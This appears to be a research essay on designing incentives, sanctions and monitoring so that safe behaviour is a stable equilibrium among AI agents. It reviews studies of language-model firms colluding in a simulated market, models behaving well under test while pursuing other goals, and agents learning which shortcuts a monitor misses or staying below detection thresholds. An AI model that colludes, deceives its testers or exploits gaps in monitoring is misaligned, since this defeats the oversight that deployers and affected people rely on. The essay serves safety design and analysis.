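# Is Equilibrium Enough? Stability as a Design Target for Multi-Agent AI Safety

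## Safe behaviour as an equilibrium: the basic ideas

Multi-agent AI safety is the study of how to keep groups of AI agents from causing harm when they interact, for example when they trade, negotiate or work on the same software. An AI agent here means a system, today usually built on a large language model, that acts towards a goal with little human supervision. Many proposals borrow a method from economics, in which the designer sets rules, including rewards and penalties, so that no agent gains by behaving unsafely while the others behave safely. Safe behaviour is then a Nash equilibrium. This is a fairly weak condition, and game theorists have long worked with stronger ones.

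The method deals with groups because testing each model alone can miss failures that arise when models interact. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argue that capable agents can produce disastrous outcomes together even if each is aligned, meaning that it acts on the values and preferences of the person it serves. In one experiment with older language models, they trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers move right to let an ambulance pass, and another on Indian rules, under which drivers move left. Both rules were sound, but together the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, report a subtler effect. Their model judged two borderline security alerts almost alike when it worked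 alone, but treated them quite differently once copies of it interacted. They tested only one small model, and their instructions rewarded agreement, so the size of the effect may not generalise. Still, a safety claim about a group has to cover how its members respond to one another as well as how each behaves alone, and game theory is the standard tool for analysing those responses.

### Games, best responses and equilibria

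A game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and each player's preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Payoffs represent these preferences as numbers, with higher numbers for outcomes the player prefers. A player need not be selfish, or even conscious. An AI agent's payoff might be the reward it was trained on, or the profit of the firm that runs it. In the simplest games, each player chooses once, without seeing the others' choices. A best response is an action that gives a player the highest possible payoff, given what the others do.

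A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, a paper of less than two pages, reached the idea by way of what he called countering. One combination of strategies counters another if each strategy in it does as well as possible against what the other players do in the original combination. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself. In symbols, write e for the combination, e₋ᵢ for the part of it that belongs to everyone except player i, and uᵢ for player i's payoff. Then e is a Nash equilibrium if

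uᵢ(e) ≥ uᵢ(x, e₋ᵢ) for every player i and every strategy x open to that player.

The inequality covers only deviations by one player at a time. It does not address what happens if two players deviate together, or if one deviates by accident and the others have to react. It also permits ties, so a player may do equally well by deviating. The equilibrium is strict if every player who deviates alone would do worse.

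Osborne (2004) gives the textbook reading of the definition in *Nash Equilibrium*. He imagines that the players for each round are drawn at random from large populations, so every player learns from experience how a typical opponent behaves. A Nash equilibrium is a steady state of this process, in which no player has a reason to deviate if everyone else keeps to it. The definition assumes that players already hold correct beliefs about one another. It doesn't explain how they form those beliefs, and Osborne notes that the theory gives no guidance on whether 10, 100 or 1,000 rounds would be enough to do so.

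A game can have several equilibria. Everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right, for example, are both strict equilibria. Other games have none unless players may randomise. In Matching Pennies, two people each show one side of a coin; one wins if the sides match, the other if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would rather have shown the other side. But if each shows heads half the time at random, each wins half the time on average, and neither can improve on that by changing strategy. This is a mixed equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which at least one player chooses at random among actions. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. In a mixed equilibrium, a player who randomises must do equally well with each action in the mix, since otherwise it would gain by dropping the worse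 one. The player could therefore switch to any one of those actions without losing anything, so a mixed equilibrium is never strict.

An action is dominant if it is best whatever the other players do, and strictly dominant if it is always strictly better than the alternatives. A player with a strictly dominant action can ignore its beliefs about the others. Game theorists do not expect to find many such actions. More typically, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a player's best action depends on what everyone else does.

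Because the definition permits ties, it allows some odd equilibria. Osborne gives the example of an election between two candidates, A and B, in which most voters prefer A but everyone votes for B. With three or more voters, no single change of vote alters the result, so nobody gains by switching, and the unanimous vote for B is a Nash equilibrium. Yet voting for A never leaves A's supporters worse off than voting for B, and in a close race it leaves them better off. Voting for A therefore weakly dominates voting for B. An ordinary Nash equilibrium can contain weakly dominated actions, though a strict one cannot, so safe behaviour can be a Nash equilibrium even when it is weakly dominated.

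### The sanction game

In a simple example, two AI agents work on the same piece of software. Each chooses either Careful (run every security check) or Cut Corners (skip them). The designer imposes a sanction s on any agent that cuts corners. The table shows one agent's payoffs, and the other's follow the same pattern.

| | The other agent is careful | The other agent cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
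| Careful | 4 | 0 |
| Cut Corners | 5 − s | 2 − s |

Without a sanction (s = 0), two careful agents earn 4 each. If only one agent cuts corners, it finishes early, collects most of the reward and earns 5. The careful agent has to do its own checks and repair the other's faults, which leaves it with 0. If both cut corners, they do quick, shoddy work and earn 2 each.

The arrangement is a small version of proposals such as *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), which subtracts a sanction from the payoff of an agent that deviates and sets that sanction above the largest gain from deviating. Here s is the average sanction per offence, so if a monitor catches only half of all offences, a fine of 3 gives s = 1.5.

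The game uses invented numbers to show how the definitions differ, not to predict what any particular model will do. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli argues that toy experiments with current language models cannot provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will act in real settings. Among her reasons are that irrelevant changes in wording strongly affect the models' behaviour, and that their training data probably included the classic games.

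Now suppose that an agent may meet any of a large number of others, and that a share p of them are careful. A careful agent earns 4 against those and 0 against the rest, which averages 4p. An agent that cuts corners averages

p(5 − s) + (1 − p)(2 − s) = 2 − s + 3p.

Being careful pays when 4p is greater than 2 − s + 3p, and this simplifies to

p > 2 − s.

Comparing the gains from cutting corners gives the same result. Before the sanction, an agent gains 1 by cutting corners against a careful opponent (5 instead of 4) and 2 against an opponent that also cuts corners (2 instead of 0). Agents are therefore more tempted to cut corners when others do, and a sanction large enough to deter an agent when others are careful may be too small when they are not. The Nash condition only tests whether the sanction is large enough when others are careful.

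| Sanction | Share of careful opponents above which being careful pays | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| s below 1 | no share is enough | both cut corners |
| s = 1 | no share is enough; a tie if all are careful | both careful (not strict); both cut corners |
| s between 1 and 2 | 2 − s | both careful (strict); both cut corners (strict); one mixed equilibrium |
| s = 2 | any share above zero | both careful (strict); both cut corners (not strict) |
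| s above 2 | none needed | both careful |

When s is below 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Cutting corners is strictly dominant, so both agents do it, although both would earn more if both were careful. Trusting the other agent doesn't change this, because an agent that is certain its opponent will be careful still gains by cutting corners.

At s = 1, careful behaviour becomes an equilibrium, but only a weak one, because being careful and cutting corners both earn 4 against a careful opponent. Against an opponent that cuts corners, being careful earns 0 and cutting corners earns 1. Being careful is therefore weakly dominated, like the vote for B. An agent that puts even a small probability on meeting a corner-cutter does better to cut corners itself.

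Once s passes 1, an agent loses by cutting corners when the other is careful, so the careful equilibrium is strict. The bad equilibrium, in which both cut corners, is also strict until s reaches 2. At s = 1.5, two careful agents earn 4 each, and either would drop to 3.5 by cutting corners. Two corner-cutters earn 0.5 each, and either would drop to 0 by becoming careful. Osborne describes a game with the same ordering of payoffs as a model of the "security dilemma" between two countries, where each likes mutual restraint best but would rather arm if the other does.

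In this range, an agent's best choice depends on the share of opponents it expects to be careful, and the formula gives the threshold. With a sanction of 1.1, careful behaviour is worthwhile only if more than 90 per cent of opponents are careful. The threshold falls to 50 per cent at 1.5 and 10 per cent at 1.9. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent is careful with probability 2 − s, which is exactly the threshold. At s = 1.5, agents are careful half the time and receive an average payoff of 2. This equilibrium is unstable because a slightly larger share of careful agents makes Careful the better choice for everyone, and a slightly smaller share makes Cut Corners better.

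Populations of language-model agents can show a similar dependence on where they start. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) had fifty copies of one model choose repeatedly between two opinions, each time after seeing what all the others currently held. When the group started evenly split, it settled on the opinion that the model itself favoured. When nine in ten started with the other opinion, virtually every run ended with the group holding that one. The effect did not appear for some pairs of opinions. These agents had no payoffs and were following the majority, so the experiment does not test the sanction game, but it suggests that a group with two resting points is possible in practice.

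At s = 2, the sanction exactly cancels what an agent gains by being careless when the other agent is careless. Above 2, being careful is strictly dominant, and the only equilibrium is for both agents to be careful. But in this game, such a sanction is more than twice as large as the one needed to make careful behaviour an equilibrium, and when monitors make mistakes, the heavy penalty falls on careful agents. With more agents and more actions, there may be no acceptable penalty that makes safe behaviour best whatever the others do.

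If reaching s = 1 is not enough, a designer could demand a further property. One is strictness, which any sanction above 1 secures. Trembling-hand perfection requires that safe behaviour remain optimal when every player makes rare mistakes. Coalition-proofness concerns groups of agents that deviate together. Evolutionary stability requires that an established safe strategy withstand a few newcomers that play differently. Convergence is a different kind of requirement, that agents which learn from experience actually reach safe behaviour. Where several equilibria could persist, stochastic stability identifies those that agents still play much of the time when small random errors keep occurring.

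## The argument that equilibrium is enough

The case for treating equilibrium as enough starts from how little a designer can know about an AI agent. Pierucci and colleagues point to experiments in which models behaved well under test while pursuing other goals elsewhere, and in which safety training failed to remove deceptive behavior. If nobody can verify what an agent wants, they argue, the designer should change the consequences of its actions rather than try to change its motives. An agent with no objection to collusion will still avoid it if it loses money by colluding.

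Suppose player i receives uᵢ(a) when the players choose the combination of actions a. The institution subtracts a sanction Sᵢ(a), so the player now receives

vᵢ(a) = uᵢ(a) − Sᵢ(a).

Let a° be the combination the designer wants, and let Δuᵢ be the most player i could gain by deviating from it alone. A player who deviates gets at most uᵢ(a°) + Δuᵢ, minus the sanction S. If S is larger than every player's Δuᵢ, the deviating player ends up with less than uᵢ(a°), so nobody gains by deviating alone. In the sanction game, this holds for any s above 1.

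This proves that a° is a strict Nash equilibrium. Pierucci and colleagues go further, describing compliance as each agent's "dominant strategy" and as its best response "regardless of internal preferences". Read literally, neither claim follows from the formula. The calculation assumes that everyone else complies. For compliance to be the best choice whatever the others do, the sanction game needs a sanction above 2. The gain Δuᵢ also depends on the agent's own preferences. An agent that valued the shortcut at 7 instead of 5 would still cut corners at s = 1.5, because it would get 5.5 instead of 4. The formula does support a weaker but useful claim, that an agent need not value compliance for its own sake if the designer can cap what it gains by deviating.

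The approach would also make safety easier to check. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, and a designer worried about bad interactions would have to test them all. Under Institutional AI, the designer checks the rules once and then only monitors each agent. This is possible because the Nash condition considers one agent deviating at a time while the rest already behave safely. To find out whether the agents would reach that equilibrium, however, the designer has to study how they respond to one another, which brings back much of the work.

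### The Cournot experiment

In a companion paper, Pierucci and colleagues tried the idea in a simulated Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms, each run by a language model, sold two products over many rounds and could see past quantities, prices and profits. Earlier research had found that such firms tend to divide the market without being told to, each specialising in a different product.

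The experiment compared three regimes. In one, the firms simply pursued profit. In another, their prompts included a written ban on collusion. In the third, a program watched the market data for signs of collusion and moved offenders from a warning to fines and, as a last resort, to a temporary suspension. The fines took 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and firms could earn their way back to good standing. The researchers state the condition for deterrence as

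pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability that evidence of collusion triggers a penalty, S is the expected cost of that penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. The product pS plays the same role as the average sanction s in the sanction game.

They ran 90 markets under each regime, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs. They graded each market from 0 (no more specialisation or concentration than in the competitive equilibrium) to 4 (severe collusion).

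| | No governance | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Markets with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Markets with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Monitoring and fines reduced collusion in all six pairings of models. The written ban made little difference on average. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it (3.60 against 2.93), but that could be chance, since each pairing had only fifteen runs.

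This is good evidence that enforcement restrains these models better than a written rule does, but weaker evidence that compliance had become an equilibrium. The system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and acted in 81 of the 90 markets. If compliance had been every firm's best response, and the firms had played it, only false alarms would have led to fines. Perhaps the expected penalty was too small, or the firms were slow to respond to it. The researchers chose the fines by screening candidate rules in trial runs, so the results do not show that the deterrence condition held. Each firm also received a notice every round about its status, the penalties and how to recover, and the comparison can't separate the effect of these notices from that of the fines.

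The ungoverned markets are just as relevant to the argument, because half of them ended in severe collusion even though competitive output was a Nash equilibrium of each single round. When rounds repeat, a firm can respond to what its rival did last time, so collusion can also be an equilibrium.

### Four premises

The argument needs four premises to get from "no agent gains by deviating alone" to "the group will behave safely": agents will reach an equilibrium, they will reach the safe one, an agent with nothing to gain will not deviate, and the payoffs are known and stay fixed.

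Nash proved that equilibria exist, but his proof does not show that agents will find one. Agents that learn from experience can keep cycling through the same strategies, and theorists have proved that broad families of learning rules fail to converge in some games.

Agents that reach an equilibrium may reach a bad one. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) distinguishes between judging a set of rules by the best solution of the resulting game and judging it by the worst. At s = 1.5, the best equilibrium of the sanction game gives each agent a payoff of 4, and the worst gives each 0.5. The argument that equilibrium is enough is based only on the best one.

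At equilibrium, an agent may be indifferent between deviating and not deviating, as in the sanction game at s = 1. According to Novikov, designers in one tradition usually assume that an indifferent agent will do what the designer prefers, and in incentive problems an arbitrarily small bonus can replace that assumption. But such a bonus does little to stop agents from deviating by mistake, because of a fault, or together with others.

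The premise about payoffs needs a longer answer because the designer may not know them, and they may change once the agents are in use.

### Payoffs that are unknown or change

The need for an upper limit on the gain from deviating is hard to reconcile with the reason for building the institution. Pierucci and colleagues expect capable models to acquire goals that their developers did not choose and may not detect. If the goals are hidden, so is the gain from pursuing them. In a market, profit is a reasonable proxy for that gain, but an agent that wants something else may accept a fine to get it. Suspension is more robust because it removes the agent's ability to act, whatever the agent wants, once a monitor has caught it.

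Even correctly measured payoffs may change. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that deploying a capable AI system changes the game its developers prepared it for. Standard training assumes that an agent's actions affect what happens next, but that its strategy does not change the rules linking actions to results. After deployment, people, institutions and other algorithms adjust to the system's behaviour. When firms introduce software to screen job applicants, for example, candidates may rewrite their CVs and recruiters may change their criteria. The more aggressively a system exploits a pattern in past data, the more reason others have to change the behaviour that produced it.

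A powerful new system can make a safe equilibrium disappear, or tip the group into a worse one, by changing which strategies are available, what participants can observe and which responses are rewarded. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that when several equilibria exist, the timing and scale of deployment may help decide which one the group ends up in, and that leaving a bad one may be hard or impossible. They therefore care more about how a society selects equilibria, and selects again when conditions change, than about convergence to any particular equilibrium, because the equilibrium itself keeps moving. They want developers to test systems against counterparts that adapt strategically, and institutions to keep pace with the systems they govern.

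Their position paper draws on known cases, such as pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high, and does not estimate how quickly payoffs change in practice. Part of the conclusion also follows from their definition of cooperation as the process of selecting equilibria. Even with a good selection process, a designer would still want to know whether today's safe outcome can survive today's disturbances.

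But their central point is easy to reproduce in the sanction game. In the earlier case, the fine was 3 and the monitor caught half of all offences. If the agents learn which shortcuts the monitor tends to miss, and its detection rate falls to 30 per cent, s drops from 1.5 to 0.9 even though the fine is unchanged, and cutting corners becomes strictly dominant.

A defender of the equilibrium approach can reply that the designer should leave a margin. The table compares a sanction just above the minimum with a much larger one. In the last row, a new tool raises the payoff from cutting corners by 0.5 whatever the other agent does, which has the same effect as lowering the sanction by 0.5.

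| | s = 1.1 | s = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the payoff from cutting corners at which careful behaviour stops being a strict equilibrium | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Proportional fall in the detection rate with the same effect | 9% | 47% |
| Share of careful opponents above which being careful pays | 90% | 10% |
| The same share after the new tool arrives | no share is enough | 60% |

The reply is good but incomplete. The new tool destroys the careful equilibrium at s = 1.1 and leaves it strict at s = 1.9. But even with the larger sanction, being careful is now the better choice only if more than 60 per cent of opponents are careful, up from 10 per cent before the tool. If only half the agents in a group are careful, being careful is no longer the better choice, so the group may not stay near the equilibrium even though it still exists.

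A margin also works better against random changes than against agents that are looking for a way round the rule. A heavier sanction gives an agent that breaks the rule anyway more reason to hide it. Pierucci and colleagues recognise the general problem and want researchers to search their institutions for loopholes, including poorly monitored states and behaviour that stays just below the detection threshold. The rules in the Cournot experiment stayed fixed throughout each run, and the researchers leave safe ways of updating them to future work. A wide margin gives a designer time to notice that the payoffs have changed, but someone still has to revise the rule.

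### Incentives described in a prompt

The agents also have to know the payoffs. A language model often learns about a sanction by reading a description of it, so its behaviour depends partly on how it interprets the text. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,535 scenarios. Each scenario presents a two-player, two-action game as a high-stakes decision, such as whether to limit autonomous weapons or whether to report tampering with a payment ledger. GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios from entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository. In the main tests, a model recommended an action for each side without seeing its recommendation for the other.

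Across 15 models, the two recommendations produced the highest total payoff in 61 per cent of cases. In the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios, where the selfish action is strictly dominant, the models cooperated 47 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 98 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus to 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. When the researchers removed the story and showed only the payoffs, the models reached the selfish equilibrium about 91 per cent of the time on average. A designer who relied on the equilibrium would therefore have predicted the models' choices well in the payoff-only games but badly in the games with a story.

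The researchers then added a description of one of five mechanisms to each scenario and tested six of the models. The added text told the model that

- the other party had sent a message stating what it intended to do;
- the other party had signed a binding contract to act in a certain way;
- a trusted mediator recommended a particular action;
- both parties faced penalties for departing from an agreed action; or
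- the other party would pay it to choose a particular action.

Without these mechanisms, the six models reached an equilibrium in 44 per cent of cases and the highest total payoff in 62 per cent. All five mechanisms made the highest total payoff more frequent, by between 3 percentage points (contracts) and 31 (the mediator). Equilibrium became more frequent by 8 points with messages and 10 with contracts, but less frequent by 5 points with payments and by 2 each with penalties and the mediator.

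These falls do not show that the models were ignoring their incentives. The scores are based on the original scenario's payoffs, but a large enough penalty would make cooperation an equilibrium of the new game. Nobody can calculate whether the penalties were large enough, because the prompts describe them only as "significant" or "substantial". For the same reason, the experiment cannot test whether models comply once the penalty exceeds the gain from deviating.

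It also can't separate the effect of an incentive from that of a suggestion. The descriptions of penalties and payments name the action the researchers want the model to choose. The mediator's recommendation does too, and it had the largest effect even though no reward or penalty was attached. Some of the improvement under the other mechanisms may also come from models following a suggestion.

In the game of Chicken, messages and contracts did harm. Each player in this game does best by being aggressive while the other gives way, and mutual aggression is the worst outcome for both. With either mechanism, each model read in its prompt that the other side would give way. Models often responded with aggression, and mutual aggression rose from 6 per cent of cases to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts. Each side's choice was a best response to the assurance in its prompt,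 but the result was not an equilibrium, because the assurances turned out to be false.

The benchmark shows that models take descriptions of institutions into account, which is useful to know if deployers plan to announce rules in prompts. It provides much less evidence about whether agents would keep complying once they learned how often penalties are imposed, because the models gave one-off advice and had nothing at stake. In the Cournot market, where firms played repeatedly for profit, a written ban had almost no effect, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say why.

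## Mistakes, faulty agents and coalitions

The Nash condition requires that no agent gains by deviating while all the others do exactly what the designer intended. Real agents will not be that reliable. A language model may misread an instruction, an attacker may take over one agent in a group, or two agents may find they do better by deviating together. Game theorists have separate tests for these cases, and an equilibrium can pass one and fail another.

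### Trembling-hand perfection

The standard test for mistakes comes from Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*. He treated perfect rationality as the limiting case of a rationality that sometimes fails. van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, sets out the construction, which starts from a perturbed version of the game. In the perturbed game, each player i has a small probability εᵢ of suffering "momentary insanity". A player in that state picks an action at random, according to fixed probabilities σᵢ that give every action some chance. Mistakes are independent across players and do not depend on what the player meant to do. A player who intends the strategy sᵢ therefore ends up choosing action c with probability

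(1 − εᵢ)sᵢ(c) + εᵢσᵢ(c).

In an equilibrium of the perturbed game, each player's intended strategy is the best available, given that everyone makes these mistakes.

A combination of strategies in the original game is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium if equilibria of the perturbed games approach it as the error probabilities shrink towards zero. Every finite game has at least one such equilibrium.

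The definition of perfect equilibrium requires only that some pattern of vanishing mistakes leads back to the equilibrium. Carbonell-Nicolau (2011), in *The Existence of Perfect Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, requires that at least one model of mistakes has an equilibrium close to the original. Failing this test is strong evidence against an equilibrium, because no pattern of rare, independent mistakes supports it. Passing is much weaker evidence in its favor, since the mistakes that support the equilibrium may not be the ones the agents actually make.

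When two players each move once, at the same time, an equilibrium is perfect exactly when neither player's strategy is weakly dominated. With three or more players, a perfect equilibrium still contains no weakly dominated strategies, but an equilibrium without them may not be perfect. This is because a strategy may be worth playing only if several opponents tend to make mistakes together, and in Selten's model, players make mistakes independently.

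It is doubtful that AI agents make mistakes independently. If two agents each skip a check 1 per cent of the time, independently, they both skip it once in 10,000 times. If they are copies of one model and fail on the same inputs, they could both skip it as often as once in 100.

The sanction game shows the test at work. At s = 1, careful behaviour is an equilibrium, but not a strict one. Suppose the opponent means to be careful but cuts corners by mistake with probability e. Then

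- Careful earns 4(1 − e);
- Cut Corners earns 4(1 − e) + e.

Cutting corners is better by e, however small e is, so both agents intend to cut corners in every perturbed game and the careful equilibrium fails. At s = 2, the test helps the designer by ruling out the bad equilibrium and keeping the careful one. Two corner-cutters would each do equally well by becoming careful, but being careful is strictly better if there is any chance that the opponent will be careful by mistake.

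Between 1 and 2, trembling-hand perfection eliminates none of the equilibria. Both strict equilibria pass, as strict equilibria always do. The mixed equilibrium also passes because each agent already chooses both actions some of the time and remains indifferent between them. Its instability does not disqualify it, since the test does not require play to return to equilibrium after a disturbance.

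### A tolerated error rate

Raising the sanction from 1 to 1.01 makes the careful equilibrium strict, so it passes the test. This changes very little in practice, because cutting corners still earns more than being careful (3.93 against 3.92) if opponents make mistakes 2 per cent of the time. The test doesn't detect this because it lets the error rate fall to zero, and once errors are rare enough, even a fixed advantage of 0.01 outweighs the risk from them.

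A designer needs to know how many mistakes the equilibrium can absorb. In the sanction game, being careful pays when the share of careful opponents is above 2 − s. If all opponents intend to be careful and a share e of them slip, the condition becomes

e < s − 1.

The tolerated error rate is 1 per cent at s = 1.01, 10 per cent at 1.1 and 50 per cent at 1.5. The designer can compare this figure with the failure rate in testing. For agents that continue to explore at random after deployment, the comparison has to include those random choices too. (The same number is the invasion barrier if the corner-cutters are newcomers who mean to cut corners.)

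*Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2026) gives a similar bound for a game in which two players try to coordinate on action A. If both choose A, each receives a. A player who chooses A while the other chooses B receives c, and choosing B yields d. If the other player chooses B by mistake with probability ε, choosing A yields (1 − ε)a + εc, which exceeds d as long as ε is below (a − d)/(a − c). A designer can therefore increase the tolerance for mistakes by widening the gap between a and d or by raising c, the payoff for being the only one to choose A.

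### Mistakes that depend on their cost

Selten's definition allows a disastrous mistake to be as likely as a trivial one, and this can produce odd results. Suppose each agent in the sanction game at s = 1 has a third action, deleting the whole project, which is always much worse for the agent that does it than either of the other actions. If the other agent deletes the project, a careful agent ends up 2 better off than one that cut corners, because it kept a backup. No sensible agent would delete the project on purpose. But if accidental deletion is as likely as accidental corner-cutting, being careful becomes the best choice, and the careful equilibrium, which was not perfect without the third action, becomes perfect.

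Roger Myerson introduced proper equilibrium in 1978 to deal with such cases. It requires that when one mistake is worse for a player than another, the worse mistake be far less likely, with the ratio of their probabilities approaching zero as mistakes become rare. Deletion then becomes too unlikely to matter, and the careful equilibrium fails again. Van Damme explains that players are assumed to try harder to avoid worse mistakes. This is reasonable for an agent that understands its own losses, but it poorly describes an agent under an attacker's control, since the attacker may choose the most damaging action available.

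In a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, mistakes never disappear. Players choose better actions more often than worse ones, and they respond to opponents who do the same. In the usual version, if one action's payoff is d higher than another's, a player chooses it exp(λd) times as often, where λ measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) pairs this concept with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards an agent for varying its choices as well as for achieving its goal.

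This version links the error rate to the sanction. With λ = 10 and s = 1.5, being careful among careful agents is worth 0.5 more than cutting corners, so an agent is careful about 148 times as often as it cuts corners. Under 1 per cent of choices are mistakes, far below the 50 per cent that the equilibrium can withstand, and there is an equilibrium in which agents are careful about 99 per cent of the time. At s = 1.1, the advantage is only 0.1, so even among careful agents, each would be careful just 2.7 times as often as it cut corners. Mistakes would then make up 27 per cent of choices, when the equilibrium can withstand only 10 per cent. Cutting corners becomes the better action, which makes it more common still, and in the only remaining equilibrium agents are careful about once in 8,000 decisions. The value of λ is invented, but in general a thin margin both makes mistakes more frequent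 and reduces how many the equilibrium can withstand.

### Punishments that nobody expects to use

So far the sanction has been automatic. Suppose instead that another agent, the enforcer, has to impose it, which lowers the enforcer's own payoff by 1. The enforcer threatens to punish anyone who cuts corners. With s = 1.5 and a careful partner, an agent gets 4 if it is careful. If it cuts corners, it gets 3.5 when the enforcer punishes it and 5 when the enforcer does nothing.

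"Be careful" and "punish every violation" form a Nash equilibrium. The agent would lose 0.5 by cutting corners, and the enforcer loses nothing by threatening to punish, because the agent never commits a violation. But once a violation has occurred, the damage is done and punishing would lower the enforcer's payoff by 1. If the enforcer cares only about its own payoff, it won't punish. An agent that foresees this will cut corners and get 5.

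The problem appears once the agent can make mistakes. If it cuts corners by accident with probability e, the threat lowers the enforcer's average payoff by e, while doing nothing leaves it unchanged. Punishing is weakly dominated, so the equilibrium is not perfect. Selten had earlier proposed subgame perfection, which also rules it out by requiring players to be in equilibrium in every self-contained later part of the game, including parts they don't expect to reach.

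An enforcer might punish early offenders to build a reputation. Selten examined this idea in a story, retold by van Damme, about a chain store that faces possible competitors in one town after another. In the last town, the store has no future competitors to deter, so it gains nothing by fighting. Competitors in the second-last town can work this out, so fighting there deters nobody either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, which implies that the store never fights. Most people find this conclusion hard to accept and expect the store to fight early on. Later models support that expectation by adding a chance that the store actually prefers to fight. Even if the chance is tiny, the store will behave as if it prefers to fight while many towns remain.

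Language models do not consistently follow either line of reasoning. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had Qwen 2.5 models play a game in which four players contribute to a shared pot. The models kept contributing in the final round, although they knew it was the last. In an earlier benchmark of 25 models, which Teo describes, the models did start defecting at the end. A designer therefore can't infer from the logic of the game alone how an enforcer will act near the end of a task.

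*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models will pay to punish, using a contribution game with seven agents and 15 rounds. In each round, each agent received 20 tokens and chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to take three from another member or to give another member one. Agents kept whatever they did not spend, so each had a reason to leave enforcement to the others.

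The models rewarded more often than they punished, with between 0 and 0.88 punishments per reward depending on the model, compared with 1.66 for human participants in an earlier study. Llama-3.3-70B agents contributed 18.7 tokens on average while hardly punishing. Agents running o1-mini contributed 5.4 and chose the group with sanctions only 28 per cent of the time, so much of the free-riding took place where nobody could punish it. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the ratio does not show how often free-riders escaped punishment, because a group in which everyone contributes has little to punish. Still, the results give no reason to assume that models will enforce a rule on one another at their own expense.

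A designer can avoid the problem by making punishment automatic. In the Cournot experiment, a program imposed the fines, so they did not depend on whether an enforcer found punishment worthwhile. The designer can also pay the enforcer more than punishment costs it, but a bounty gives it a reason to report violations that never happened.

### Coalitions and agents with unknown goals

Trembling-hand perfection covers small, accidental departures. Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, argues that in large systems designers should also expect faulty players and colluding ones. He describes two properties that address them:

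- A strategy combination is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k players can gain by deviating together.
- It is t-immune if, whatever up to t players do, the players who keep to their strategies are no worse off.

A (k,t)-robust equilibrium has both properties. The formal definition in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2018) also requires that the coalition of k players cannot gain, whatever the other t players do, including helping it. An ordinary Nash equilibrium is (1,0)-robust.

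Halpern illustrates resilience with a game in which each player chooses 0 or 1. If everyone chooses 0, each receives 1. If exactly two players choose 1, those two receive 2 and the rest receive nothing. In every other case, everyone receives nothing. When everyone chooses 0, a player who switches alone drops from 1 to nothing, so the equilibrium is strict and also passes Selten's test. But any two players can double their payoff by switching together, so the equilibrium is not 2-resilient.

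The Cournot market has the same weakness, because two firms that restrict output together both earn more than they would by competing. The deterrence condition that Pierucci and colleagues use is in effect a condition on a coalition of two.

Ordinary resilience rules out only deviations that benefit every member of a coalition, while strong resilience rules out any that benefit at least one member. Abraham and colleagues wanted the stronger version for cases where one player controls the coalition, for example by hijacking several nodes in a network, or can buy the others' help. Strong resilience is also the natural choice if one company might run many of the agents.

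Resilience also depends on whether coalition members can communicate. In one of their examples, a player can pass and receive 1, or guess another player's secret bit, receiving 5 if right and losing 5 if wrong. A blind guess earns 0 on average, so everyone passes, and no coalition of three can do better without communicating. If the members can talk, the player who knows the bit can reveal it to the guesser, who then earns 5 instead of 1, so the equilibrium no longer holds. A resilience test that keeps agents from exchanging messages may therefore overstate resilience.

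Coalition-proof equilibrium is a less demanding concept, because it only has to withstand joint deviations that the deviators would stick to. In the sanction game with s below 1, two corner-cutters would both gain by becoming careful together, so cutting corners is not 2-resilient. But each would then gain by cutting corners again, so their joint deviation doesn't count and the bad equilibrium is coalition-proof.

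A designer cannot reliably set sanctions for agents with hidden goals, but immunity offers some protection against them. Abraham and colleagues suggest thinking of the t unpredictable players as rational players whose preferences nobody else knows. Halpern gives the example of Gnutella, a file-sharing network in which sharing had drawbacks for users and no obvious benefit. Almost 70 per cent of users shared nothing, yet the top 1 per cent of sharing hosts supplied nearly half of all responses, perhaps because their users enjoyed sharing. A t-immune equilibrium protects the other players even if nobody knows the t players' motives.

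### When the error is itself the harm

An error can threaten safety by changing what other agents do. If agents see enough of their partners cutting corners, they may decide to cut corners as well. An error can also cause harm directly, such as when one agent deletes a database or sends money to a fraudster, even if every other agent behaves correctly.

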